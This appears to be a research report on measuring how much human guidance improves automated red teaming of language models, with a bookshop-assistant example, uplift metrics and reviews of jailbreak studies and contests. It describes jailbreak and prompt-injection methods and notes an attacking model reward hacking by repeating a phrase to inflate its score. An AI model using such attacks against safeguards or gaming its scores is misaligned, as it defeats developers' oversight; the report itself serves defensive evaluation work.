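# Measuring How Much Human Guidance Adds to Automated Red Teaming

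## Red teaming and the points where a person can guide it

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose, with permission, to find its failures before others do. Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, trace the practice to national security, where people used it to look for weaknesses in military decisions, and from there to cybersecurity. The term usually has a narrower meaning when applied to language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that most people at that year's DEF CON hacking conference took "AI red-teaming" to mean testing a model by sending it hostile prompts. Breaking into the software and networks around the model is a different job that requires different expertise.

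A hypothetical online bookshop runs a chat assistant, which the owner has instructed never to give away the ending of a mystery novel. The owner asks a tester to get endings out of it anyway. The assistant, together with any safeguards, is the *target*, and each message the tester sends it is a *query*. If a message or conversation gets the assistant to name the murderer, the tester has found a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards ought to block. A template that works for nearly every novel in the shop, with only the title changed, is a *universal jailbreak*. It is far more serious than a wording that works for one novel, because anyone who obtains it can reuse it without skill.

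Suppose the assistant can also read customer reviews and put books in a shopper's basket. A publisher hides an instruction in a review to add one of its own books to every order. When a shopper asks for a summary of the reviews, the assistant reads the instruction and adds the unwanted book to the basket. In this kind of attack, called *prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in material an AI agent reads so that the agent acts against its user. It differs from a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker.

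The owner may decide that the assistant cannot reliably withhold endings on its own and add a *safeguard classifier*, a separate model that screens questions or answers and blocks those that contain an ending. A classifier that blocks all talk of plot protects the endings but leaves the assistant of little use to the shop. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood universal jailbreaks through thousands of hours of human red teaming but refused too many harmless requests. A later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused only 0.05% of production traffic, and in more than 1,700 hours of red teaming no attack drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. When a classifier is present, a tester must get past both it and the assistant, often without knowing which of them stopped a failed attempt.

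Someone also has to decide whether an attack worked. An assistant leaks something when it advises the reader to keep an eye on the gardener, but not when it confidently names the wrong murderer. The *judge* is the person or model that decides such cases and rates how severe the result is. Judges have no agreed scale to use. When Anthropic proposed one in 2026, it noted that some jailbreaks unlock minor misbehaviour and others a wide range of harmful outputs, and that developers and governments lack common terms for the difference. The *attack success rate* also depends on whether the tester counts attempts or targets. Suppose the owner is choosing between ten versions of the assistant, and the tester sends 100 messages to each. Sixty of the 1,000 messages succeed, spread over eight versions. The rate is then 6% of attempts or 80% of targets, and a report is close to useless if it gives one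 figure without saying which of the two it is.

### The attack loop

Attackers seldom succeed with their first message. They try something, look at what comes back and change it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, put this into a loop of four steps, which they present as the common structure under many successful attacks, whether a program or a person carries them out. In the bookshop it would run like this:

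| Step | What a program does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | A language model writes a batch of new messages or alters earlier ones | The tester writes or edits a message, often on a hunch about how the assistant works |
| Score | A second model rates each reply, say from 1 to 10, for how much of the ending it gives away | The tester reads the reply and notices a hesitation or a half-slip |
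| Select | The program keeps the highest-rated messages, and some that differ from the rest | The tester keeps whatever looks promising, sometimes for reasons hard to express as a number |
| Update | The program feeds the kept messages and their scores into the next batch, or adjusts the attacking model itself | The tester revises a theory of what the defence is doing and plans the next attempt |

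Nasr and colleagues built several kinds of programs on this pattern. Their search attack stores past attempts in a database, shows some of them to a language model with their scores, and asks for eight new candidates at a time. Their reinforcement learning attack runs 32 sessions per sample. In each session, the attacking model gets five tries, with the target's reply and a score after each. A training algorithm then shifts the model toward whatever scored well. They also ran a gradient attack, which uses the target's internal workings to calculate which fragments of text to swap, though they consider gradient attacks still unreliable against language models.

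The human attackers in the same study were more than 500 entrants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They typed attacks into a text box, watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded, and learned at the end whether they had tricked it. Shorter attacks earned more points, so contestants had a reason to keep refining an attack that already worked.

Scoring is perhaps the hardest of the four steps to automate. A bare yes or no doesn't show which failed attempts came close. Nine hundred refusals from the bookshop assistant all count as zero, including the one in which it began a sentence about the gardener and broke off, so the search becomes little better than guessing. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a critic model supply written comments and a graded score. But a graded score only approximates success, and a program will find ways to raise it without succeeding, a failure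 known as *reward hacking*. In one of their runs, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which worked because language models tend to echo recent text. The run revealed nothing about the defence. A person reading the transcripts would spot this quickly.

### Where guidance enters

An *automated attacker* is a program or model that proposes, tests and refines attacks with no person acting during the run. *Human guidance* is anything a person contributes to its search before or during the run. A person can guide the search in five ways: choosing goals, writing seed strategies, redirecting a stalled run, judging results and building the attack tool.

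A program that searches for endings will not report that the assistant also reads out other customers' addresses, so a person has to think of testing for that. CSET likewise noted that the automation frameworks shown at DEF CON cannot decide for their users what kinds of failure to test for. The wording of the goal also affects how often attacks succeed. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, took instructions from five real exercises, rewrote them into 45 versions that named different harms more or less precisely, and gave each version to the same automated attacker, which made 22,500 attacks in total on five target models. Against the largest target, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, and 5.3% when they named one specific, heavily guarded harm. But for psychological harm, pooled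 over all five targets, the most specific wording did slightly better than the broadest. Changing the kind of harm altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, close to the 1.31 for changing the target model.

A *seed strategy* is an attack idea that a person writes and gives to the automated attacker at the start. The bookshop tester might have noticed that the assistant is less strict when the conversation turns to literary themes, and suggest that the program begin there. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that an automated system for refining attacks, built by government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, produced an effective universal jailbreak from a less effective one. Part of the credit belongs to the person or program that found the weaker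 version. Feffer and colleagues roughly measured the effect of a milder kind of help, which was adding worked examples to the instructions. Attempts succeeded 21.7% of the time with examples and 14.4% without. That comparison rests on only five source texts, which also differed in other ways, so the examples may not account for all of the difference.

Programs also get stuck. A run may spend 300 queries on small variations of one idea that will never work on the assistant, and a person who checks on it can tell the program to drop the idea. *Claudini* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent invents, codes and tests new attack algorithms in a loop. The loop runs by itself, but its designers left room for a person to intervene if the agent stalls or starts gaming its score. In one series of 100 experiments, the researchers twice moved the agent to a different target model when progress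 levelled off. These two decisions took very little labour, but it is harder to say how much they helped.

Judging is the most familiar of the five human tasks. At DEF CON, a team of judges graded reports by hand all weekend. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks manually and used human judges for contest entries where the automatic check had failed. Models now do much of this work. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a test of two Anthropic models, used the majority vote of three judge models to check every apparent success. A human verdict counts as guidance if it is fed back into the loop to steer the search, but a verdict given after the run has ended only measures the attack.

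The fifth point, building the tool, comes before any run begins, and it is easy to overlook for that reason.

### What a "fully automated" attacker inherits

Nobody intervenes during a fully automated run, but people make many decisions before it starts. Nasr and colleagues picked, for each defence, the attack they thought most likely to beat it. They gave the reinforcement learning attacker the methods section of the paper describing the defence, and wrote different scoring functions for different defences. For the search attack, another model drafted the standing instructions, including tips and rules, and a person then edited them.

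*Claudini* allows an estimate of how much an agent gains from one kind of earlier human work. The agent normally starts with a library of 33 attack methods designed by human researchers, along with their past results. In a second condition, it started with just one of them. The experiment tracked a loss, a number that falls as the attack gets closer to forcing the intended output. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the loss to 0.12 with the full library and to 2.12 with the single method. For GPT-5.5, the losses were 1.06 and 6.03. The agents had internet access in both conditions, and Claude used it to find another published method, so the gap may understate how much these systems depend on earlier human work. The comparison does not measure what a person would add by guiding the agent during the run.

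Feffer and colleagues conclude from their results that automation "does not remove humans from the loop". That is true, and it makes a person's contribution harder to measure, because there is no attacker entirely free of human knowledge to use as a baseline. A tester can instead take a particular tool, with everything its makers put into it, and measure how much further it gets when somebody guides it.

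### From hired testers to models that attack models

In 2022 Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack a chatbot, with instructions as loose as "make the AI behave badly". The same year Ethan Perez and colleagues had one language model write test questions for another. According to *TriPlay-RL* (2026), these early automated attacks lacked variety and wasted queries. Later researchers treated the task as a search problem, rewarded novelty and let the attacking model adapt to the target's replies. Dangerous subjects still required experts. Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* called for 100 or more hours of expert time in a domain, though it already aimed to turn what the experts learned into automated tests. Zhang and colleagues list lower cost, greater scale and sparing workers from distressing material as reasons for firms to automate. When Feffer and colleagues reviewed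 228 published exercises and methods in November 2026, 190 were automated. Some agents now write attack algorithms themselves. Others search for jailbreaks on their own, including Anthropic's Anvil, on which Skye and Eam modeled their work in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (2026).

### When there is money for only one test

The bookshop owner has a fixed *budget*, which may be measured in money, hours, queries or computing. It covers either an automated attacker running all weekend or a shorter run guided by an experienced tester. Suppose the owner chooses the weekend run and the assistant leaks no endings. How reassuring that is depends on what the tester would have added. The automated result is a good substitute for the guided test if the tester would have added very little. But if the tester would have added a great deal, the assistant may still be highly vulnerable to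 a rival who has the same program and a skilled person to guide it. Paying for an expert who adds nothing is also a mistake, because that money could have bought more queries.

The owner needs to know the *guidance uplift*, which is the gain in attack power of a *guided team* (an automated attacker and the person or people guiding it) over the same automated attacker alone at the same budget. Most of the better-known findings don't measure this. Nasr and colleagues report that contestants collectively beat every scenario in a comparison where the search attack beat 69%, but the people and the program worked separately. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining the two, but they argue from the history of content moderation and did not measure a combined team. An owner could accept both conclusions and still not know whether to pay for the tester. Finding out requires a trial in which both sides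 use the same program and only one adds a person.

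## Stating exactly what is to be estimated

Suppose the bookshop owner runs that trial over many versions of the assistant. Let *b* stand for the budget, A(b) for the chance that the automated attacker alone breaks a target before the budget runs out, and G(b) for the chance that the guided team does. The guidance uplift at that budget is

U(b) = G(b) − A(b)

If the program alone gets an ending from 50% of the assistants in a weekend, and the guided team gets one from 65%, then U is 15 percentage points. Both must face the same targets and the same judge, and the guide's time counts against *b*, as computing does. How to value that time is a separate problem. Because the guide's time counts, guidance can weaken the attack and make U negative, for example if the guide uses half the weekend reading transcripts and then directs the program to an approach that fails.

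An estimate of how much human guidance adds applies to the specific program, targets and guides studied. A better program may leave a guide less to add, or it may help a skilled guide add more, so an estimate made with last year's program may not hold for this year's.

Most papers on AI risk use "uplift" to mean how much a model helps a person, the reverse of what this report measures. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists such studies for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the studies don't share a unit. One tested the difference between group averages and found no significant difference. Another reported ratios, 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. A ratio omits the starting point, so a rise from 1% to 4% and a rise from 20% to 80% are both fourfold.

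*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a comparison close to U, though for fixing models rather than attacking them. AI agents searched for training methods that reduce faults such as deception. Agents that began from human ideas did no better than agents that began without them, so the uplift was about zero for that task and that kind of guidance. The agents' best methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, but an agent that outperforms all of them may still benefit from a human hint.

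### The extra budget that would replace a guide

Differences in percentage points are hard to interpret near 0% and 100%. Suppose a program has a 1% chance of success in each hour it runs, and a guided team achieves in one hour what the program achieves in three.

| Budget | Program alone | Guided team | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 4.9% | 14.0% | 9.1 points |
| 50 hours | 39.5% | 77.9% | 38.4 points |
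| 300 hours | 95.1% | 99.99% | 4.9 points |

The guide does equally good work in every row, yet U goes from 9 points to 38 and back down to 5. The budget multiple *k* stays put. It is the number for which

A(kb) = G(b)

or in words, how many times the budget the program alone would need to match the guided team. Here *k* is 3 throughout. To find it in practice, a tester keeps running the program alone until its success rate reaches the guided team's. If the bookshop program breaks 50% of the assistants after one weekend and needs four weekends to reach 65%, *k* is 4.

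An evaluator learns more from *k* than from U when nearly all attacks fail or nearly all succeed. *k* is also better for choosing between a guide and more computing, and for forecasting. If *b* counts computing and its price halves every year, a *k* of 4 means that in two years an attacker with no guide can match today's guided attacker for the same money. U is better for judging how likely a break is on a fixed budget.

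Anthropic has already used a multiple of this kind to compare defences. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's automated attacker Anvil, the company counted how many requests Anvil needed before half its sessions produced a substantial leak of a model's hidden reasoning. For Claude Opus 5.5, the count was about 3.4 times higher with the current safeguard classifier than with an early one (9,003 requests against 2,631).

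Sometimes no *k* exists. If the program levels off at 60% however long it runs, and the guided team reaches 65%, no amount of money will let the program match the guided team. An evaluator should report this explicitly, because it means a longer automated run can't replace the guided test.

### Three baselines

A guided team can look good or bad depending on what it is compared with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI on many kinds of tasks. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 standard deviations. The results vary widely between experiments, and the 171 may not be typical, so these averages show how changing the baseline can reverse a conclusion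 but don't predict what would happen in red teaming.

Guidance uplift compares the combination with the AI alone, which neither figure does. The same team's earlier *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) calls this comparison "AI augmentation" and analyses it separately from the other two.

A guided attacker can be compared with three different baselines: the program alone with the full budget, whichever of the person and the program does better with the full budget, and the two working separately with half the budget each. Suppose that with half the budget, the program breaks 40% of targets and the person breaks 30%. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of targets, so at least one succeeds on 58%. Suppose also that with the full budget, the program alone breaks 50%, the person alone breaks 45%, and the guided team breaks 65%.

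| Baseline | Baseline success | Gain of the guided team |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 50% | 15 points |
| Better of the two (here the program) | 50% | 15 points |
| Working apart, budget split | 58% | 7 points |

A person and the program working separately beat the program alone by 8 points, even without any guidance. The second half of the budget adds only 10 points when spent on the program, because its best attacks have already been tried, but 18 when spent on a person who tries different ones. So 8 of the 15 points gained over the program alone come from adding a second kind of attacker, and only 7 come from having the two work together.

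The choice of baseline depends on the decision. A bookshop owner who has already hired a tester, and is deciding whether the tester and the program should work together or attack separately, needs the 7-point gain. An owner who wants to know how much more dangerous a rival with the same program would become with a skilled helper needs the 15-point gain. The better-of-two baseline matters when people are the stronger side. If people alone had broken 55% of the targets, the team's gain over the better attacker would have been 10 points, and an owner who quoted only the 15-point gain would have credited the combination with some of what people could do by themselves.

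### The independence assumption

The 58% depends on multiplying the two failure rates, which is correct only if people are equally likely to fail on a target whether or not the program fails on it.

Pharmacologists call the same arithmetic *Bliss independence*. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* illustrates it with an organism exposed to two poisons, each of which may damage a different vital system. *The many dimensions of combination therapy* explains that the rule was meant for drugs that act on different sites, and that drugs acting on the same site need a different rule, *Loewe additivity*. The choice of rule can decide whether a combination counts as better than its parts. *What is synergy?* (Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio, 2015) recounts that researchers meeting in Saariselkä, Finland, in 1992 agreed that anyone who claims synergy should name the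 rule. Red teamers should do the same, writing "7 points over independent work" rather than "7 points of synergy".

Is independence plausible for a person and a program? Probably not quite. Some assistants are simply harder to break, whoever attacks them. Software engineers met this problem when they combined methods of finding bugs. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) credits Littlewood and colleagues with the idea of a *difficulty function*, which gives the chance that a method misses each particular fault. *A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) uses the covariance of two such functions, a measure of how far they rise and fall together, to describe how alike two methods are. Applied to attackers, the chance that both fail is

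(program's average failure) × (people's average failure) + covariance

Suppose half the targets are easy and half are hard. The program breaks 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and people break 55% and 5%, so their averages are still 40% and 30%. The covariance between their success rates is then 0.075. Both fail on 49.5% of targets, so working apart they break 50.5% instead of 58%. The guided team's gain over working apart more than doubles, from 7 points to 14.5, even though the overall success rates of the program, the people and the guided team are the same as in the original example.

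If the program breaks every target that people break, the two working apart break 40% of targets. If they never break the same target, they break 70%. The guided team's 65% could therefore be anywhere from 25 points better than working apart to 5 points worse.

In the example, two independent runs of the program at half budget would break 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64% of targets, but one run at full budget breaks only 50%. Either the program becomes less effective as it runs, or some targets resist it however long it runs. In the latter case, people may find those targets hard too. A tester can avoid assuming independence by having people and the program attack the same targets separately and counting the targets that at least one of them breaks.

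### Choosing the outcome

So far this report has treated a target as either broken or not. Evaluators also care how soon an attack works, how much harm it unlocks, how many requests it works on and how many different routes the attackers find. The results that 智东西 reports for Anvil and for human testers cover all of these. They compare people against automation, so they don't measure uplift, but they show how much results can differ from one measure to another.

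| Outcome | Human testers | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Success within about 102,200 requests | First substantial leak | Leaks on at least 38 of 76 tasks |
| Requests before the first success | About 102,200 | 435 |
| Severity of the jailbreaks found | Ahead in none of 24 comparisons, level in one | Ahead in 23 |
| Universality | Two best candidate templates | Three templates, more severe on average and at worst |
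| Range of strategies | 48 types | 36 types |

The top two rows come from attempts to extract hidden reasoning, and the other three from tests of biological safeguards. Anvil leads on everything except range. Of the 54 types of strategy, people and Anvil both used 30, only people used 18, and only Anvil used 6. These counts are rough because Claude did the sorting and worked from samples of the transcripts. The large overlap is one more reason to doubt that people and programs fail independently. According to 智东西, the worst leaks that people and Anvil found in the hidden-reasoning test were about equally severe, although Anvil needed 1/235 as many requests to find its first.

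A guided team could show a similar split against its own program. Suppose the bookshop tester suggests a conversation about literary themes. The guided team gets its first ending after 40 queries, where the program alone needed 400, and it gets the murderer's motive as well as the name. But it spends the rest of the weekend refining that one idea. By Sunday night it has found three distinct strategies, while the program alone found nine, and its best template works on 6 novels out of 20, while the program's best works on 11. Guidance has improved speed and severity but reduced range and universality. An owner who wants to repair the assistant may prefer the unguided run, because it found more distinct strategies to fix.

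Speed must be defined carefully because some attacks never succeed. If a tester averages the time to first success over successful runs only, an attacker that gives up on every hard target looks fast. For Anvil, Anthropic reported the point by which half of all runs had succeeded. This measure includes failed runs, but it is undefined if fewer than half of the runs succeed.

Severity is harder still. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks adds up four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The total falls into one of five levels. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so averaging the level numbers would understate the worst findings. Reporting the share of runs that reach a given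 level is safer.

The fourth score is a problem for a study of guidance because it gives zero to a technique that takes months of specialist work to find. An attack that only an expert guide could have found would lose points for needing the expert, whose contribution the study is trying to measure. The scores for what an attack unlocks and how widely it works don't have this problem, but the score for what it unlocks depends on when the judge assigns it. In Anthropic's worked example, a jailbreak that helps a model find the software flaw Log4Shell is serious in December 2021 and rates zero today, because every scanner now detects that flaw. Judges should score both sides of a trial as of the same date and against the same list of existing tools.

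### Discovery rate and discovery time

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, applies two of these measures to a well-guarded target. Human testers tried to get the model to answer eight forbidden questions. The paper defines a *high-risk vulnerability* as an attack that gets answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. This definition combines severity and universality in a single yes-or-no test. The paper then divides the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries to get a *vulnerability discovery rate*, and records how long each successful attack took to develop.

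Testing found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the previous generation of safeguards over 695,000 queries, or 0.019 per thousand. It found one in the production version over about 198,000 queries, or 0.005 per thousand. The tester who found that one reported 30 hours of work, the longest *minimum discovery time* of the four systems compared.

The systems rank differently depending on the measure. An intermediate version, which used two classifiers in sequence, looks slightly stronger than the production version by mean discovery time, but the intermediate version's mean was 33 hours and the production version's rests on a single attack. The intermediate version's discovery rate was nearly twice as high, which suggests it was weaker. The minimum discovery time tends to fall as more people try, because each newcomer may get lucky early, and the production version faced fewer than a third as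 many queries as the oldest system. For this reason, the researchers rightly treat the discovery rate as their main measure, though a rate based on one discovery could easily have been zero or twice as high.

The 30 hours count only the work of the tester who succeeded. All testers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, so an attacker who hired similar people at random should expect to need closer to 1,736 hours of work than 30.

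A trial of guidance should divide the number of vulnerabilities found by the total budget rather than by the number of queries. Suppose an unguided program and a guided one have equal budgets, and half of the guided program's budget pays for the human guide. The unguided program sends 10,000 queries and finds two vulnerabilities, while the guided one sends 5,000 and also finds two. Guidance has doubled the rate per query, but both programs found the same number of vulnerabilities for the same money.

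### The average guide and the best guide

G(b) also depends on who is guiding. Suppose ten testers each guide the same program, which breaks 50% of targets alone. Nine make no difference and one raises the success rate to 95%. The average uplift is 4.5 percentage points, and the best guide's uplift is 45. The average is the right figure for a company that plans to hire testers for routine work and can't tell in advance who is good. It would badly mislead someone deciding whether to release a model that could help with a weapon, because once the best tester finds a universal jailbreak, other people can reuse it.

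A small average uplift can also produce a much larger increase in the chance that at least one of many attackers succeeds. If 50 people attack independently and each has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. Raising each person's chance by 2 points, to 4%, raises that chance by 23 points, to about 87%.

Nasr and colleagues take the strictest view, that a defence should be judged against the strongest possible attacker, with no artificial limit on computing. They want to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to beat. On that view *k* hardly matters, and guidance counts only if it opens targets that the program alone would never open. This standard is sensible for a claim that a defence is robust. A developer deciding whether to release a model usually has a narrower question, because a real attacker has limited money and time, and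 the developer may not expect to face the strongest attacker imaginable. For that decision, the relevant figure is the uplift from the best guide a plausible attacker could recruit, at a budget within that attacker's means.

The best of ten guided runs will usually beat a typical unguided run even if guidance does nothing, because it was selected as the best. A fair comparison is with the best of ten unguided runs. Alternatively, the tester can pick out the top guide and measure that person again on new targets.

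Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* applied a best-attacker standard to the people in its biological tests, comparing the automated system with the best human submission on each of the 24 combinations of question and classifier. But the best entrant in a bounty programme is not necessarily the best attacker. Experts who tested the two-classifier version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* outside the bounty put in substantial effort and used automated tools, and they found universal jailbreaks that the bounty's entrants had missed.

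## Evidence from contests and platform logs

Three studies often cited in arguments over whether people or programs are better at attacking AI systems seem to contradict each other. Hired testers easily beat programs in 2024. In logs from a practice platform, published in April 2025, programs did much better than people. In a prize contest reported that October, people as a group beat a search program, but two of the three individuals who tried every shared scenario did worse than the program. In each study, the human and automated attacks also differed in some other way, such as the format of the attack, the skill of the attackers or the number of attempts. None of the three studies compared a program guided by people with the same program working alone.

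### Hired testers and single-message programs

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four defences built on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. Attackers tried to get the defended models to comply with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The human attackers were experienced, and most had tested at least three leading models before those models were released. Each had up to 30 minutes per request in an ordinary chat window, and as many as three people could try the same request, each starting from scratch. For comparison, the researchers ran six published attack programs. They also combined the six into an "ensemble", which counted a request as broken if any program broke it.

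| Defence | People | Six programs pooled | Best single program | People's lead over the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% | 43.4 points |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% | 65.4 points |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% | 19.6 points |

The percentages are shares of the 240 requests. People also succeeded on 70.4% of them against the fourth defence, a closed system called CYGNET, whose developers had reported that none of the automated attacks they tried succeeded. CYGNET therefore looked stronger than RR against automated attacks but was weaker against people. Li and colleagues did not run the automated attacks on CYGNET and warn against comparing the 70.4% directly with the developers' zero, but the reversal is a reason not to rank defences by automated results alone.

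The lead of 19.6 to 65.4 points reflects both human skill and a different kind of attack. Every program had to succeed with a single message, while people could hold a conversation, and 92% of their successful jailbreaks on HarmBench took more than one message. In the bookshop example, a program would get one message to demand the ending, while a tester could chat with the assistant about mystery novels for half an hour. Separating the two effects would require also testing programs that converse and people who get only one message. The researchers knew of an automated attack that worked over several messages, but its makers had not yet released the code. The researchers suggest limiting people to one message as future work. The 8% of human jailbreaks that took a single message are not a substitute for that test, because nobody had asked the testers to be brief.

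Some other differences favoured the programs, and some favoured the people. Two of the six programs could read the model's internal workings, which the people could not. People could change the setting that controls how random the model's replies are. People had a time limit, while the programs had a fixed number of steps, and the researchers report that the human testing cost orders of magnitude more. The grading was stricter for people. A grading model screened the programs' results and one person confirmed them, but each human jailbreak needed a person's approval first and could then be rejected by the same model. The model rejected 6% to 12% of the human jailbreaks that reviewers had accepted, depending on the defence.

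The pooled column is also evidence against the independence assumption. Given their separate success rates, the six programs would together have broken about 86% of the requests on DERTA if they had failed independently. They actually broke 68%, so even programs that work in quite different ways fail on many of the same requests.

A smaller test in the same study suggests that subject knowledge matters as well as skill at jailbreaking. The researchers took a model from which developers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge, and had the testers spend 240 hours trying to recover answers to 43 questions. The testers beat the pooled programs by 25.6 points, but succeeded less often than they had against any of the HarmBench defences. They had no technical training in biosecurity, and the researchers suspect that attackers with such training would do better.

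Li and colleagues released 537 of the successful conversations as a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), with the testers' notes on why they wrote what they did. They suggest using it to train models that attack over several messages. MHJ gives an automated attacker a set of human strategies to start from, so comparing the same attacker with and without it would measure how much those strategies help. The study did not make that comparison. Its six programs are also from an earlier generation than systems such as Anvil, so the size of the human lead is now mostly of historical interest.

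### A platform where automation came out ahead

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 400 days of logs from Crucible, a free site where anyone can practise attacking language models. Each of its 30 challenges hides a secret, often in a chatbot's instructions, and users solve a challenge by extracting its secret. They could type into a chat page or send messages from a program, for which the site supplied sample code. The logs cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users. Only 2% succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they took on.

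The researchers compared success for each pairing of a user with a challenge. Users who worked only by hand solved the challenge 47.6% of the time, and users who automated at least part of the work solved it 69.5% of the time. Automation was rare. It appeared in 347 pairings, or about 5.2% of the total. (The paper calls the 5.2% a share of users in one place and of attacks in another, but the number fits the pairings.)

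Manual solves were usually faster than automated ones, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6. The paper reports a 5.2-fold advantage, though those medians imply nearly eightfold. Mulla and colleagues point out that nobody bothers to automate a puzzle that takes a few minutes by hand, so the quick solves are mostly manual. Timing also started at the first attempt, which leaves out any time a user spent writing code beforehand.

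The bigger problem is that users chose whether to automate, and those who did may have been more skilled or more patient than the rest. Suppose 1,000 people try a puzzle on which automation doesn't help. 900 are casual visitors who solve it 45% of the time, and 100 are experienced attackers who solve it 70% of the time. Half of the experienced attackers write a program out of habit, and none of the casual visitors do. The logs will show a success rate of 70% for automation and 46% for manual work. This 24-point gap is slightly larger than the one on Crucible, yet it comes entirely from who chose to automate. Random assignment would remove the problem, but a public website cannot easily require its visitors to write code.

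The choice of challenge could bias the result the other way, since people are more likely to automate the hard ones. Comparing the two approaches within each challenge avoids this bias, and automation still did better on 25 of the 30. However, many of those comparisons use very little data. On a challenge called "turtle", automation succeeded 75% of the time and manual work 8%, but the 75% appears to be three people out of four. Comparing within a challenge also does not control for differences in skill.

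There is also some doubt about which sessions were automated, because the logs did not record it and the researchers had to infer it from behaviour. They first labelled sessions with ten requests or fewer as manual, and sessions with more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in a minute, as automated. They trained a classifier on those labels and then had two language models read the doubtful sessions. Claude 3.7 labelled 580 sessions as automated, while GPT-4o labelled 881. The researchers think they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

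Rules of this kind make the label depend on persistence. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions 8.0, so automated sessions had about 59 times as many chances to succeed. A comparison at equal budgets might give quite different results, however one counts the budget.

In 160 of the paper's 347 pairings, the user relied on automation alone and solved the challenge 76.9% of the time. In the other 187, which the paper calls "hybrid", the user mixed automated and manual sessions and solved it 63.1% of the time. This 14-point gap does not measure guidance uplift, because the hybrid group includes anyone who used both methods on the same challenge, in any order. Someone who fails by hand for an hour and then writes a program counts as hybrid, while someone whose program works at once has no reason to try by hand. The hybrid group therefore probably contains the harder cases.

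People wrote and ran all the automation. A user in the purely automated group picked the idea, adapted the code, and could rewrite it between sessions after seeing what failed. Crucible had no automated attacker working without guidance, so the gap between 69.5% and 47.6% is between people who had programs and people who didn't. At best, it measures how much a program adds to a person, which is the reverse of guidance uplift.

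### A prize contest alongside automated attacks

Nasr and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison, because their contestants and one of their programs attacked some of the same targets. Their wider aim was to break 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The table gives the results by type of defence, with a dash where Nasr and colleagues report no result for a method.

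| Type of defence | Search attack | Reinforcement learning attack | Gradient attack | Contestants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Over 95% on two defences | 98% on one | 96% on one | 265 and 178 successful attacks on two |
| Training on known attacks | 96% on one | 100% on two | – | – |
| Separate filter models | About 90% or more on three, 71% on one | – | – | 123 successful attacks under the strictest setting |
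| Checks that rely on a secret | 76% on one, 95% when told how it worked | Over 80% on one | – | 69 successful attacks on one |

The human column contains counts because the contest doesn't yield a meaningful success rate. The researchers do give the share of contest submissions that succeeded against the same models with and without a defence. In 17 of 30 such pairs, attacks succeeded more often with the defence on. With Spotlighting, a defence that marks which text the model should trust, the share of submissions that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. The contest's reward for short attacks may explain these increases, since each trimmed version of a winning attack counted as another success. The defences themselves are unlikely to have helped the attackers.

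An appendix to the paper compares people with the search attack on the 29 scenarios that both attempted. These are prompt injections against agents in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with email, calendars and chat. Contestants had to get the agent to finish both the user's task and the attacker's, which was a harder test than the search attack faced. The researchers dropped that requirement when reporting the human results. Together, the contestants broke all 29 scenarios, while the search attack broke 69% with up to 800 queries for each.

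That comparison is between one run of a program and the combined attempts of a crowd. Several hundred people may have tried a given scenario, and only one had to succeed. The program ran once, with no restarts, and the researchers say its results varied a lot from run to run. If it had the same 69% chance of breaking every scenario, two independent runs would break 90% of them and four would break 99%. If it failed on the same nine scenarios every time, extra runs would add nothing. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but the paper doesn't include the repeated runs needed to find out. Letting one run continue longer is unlikely to help, since the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

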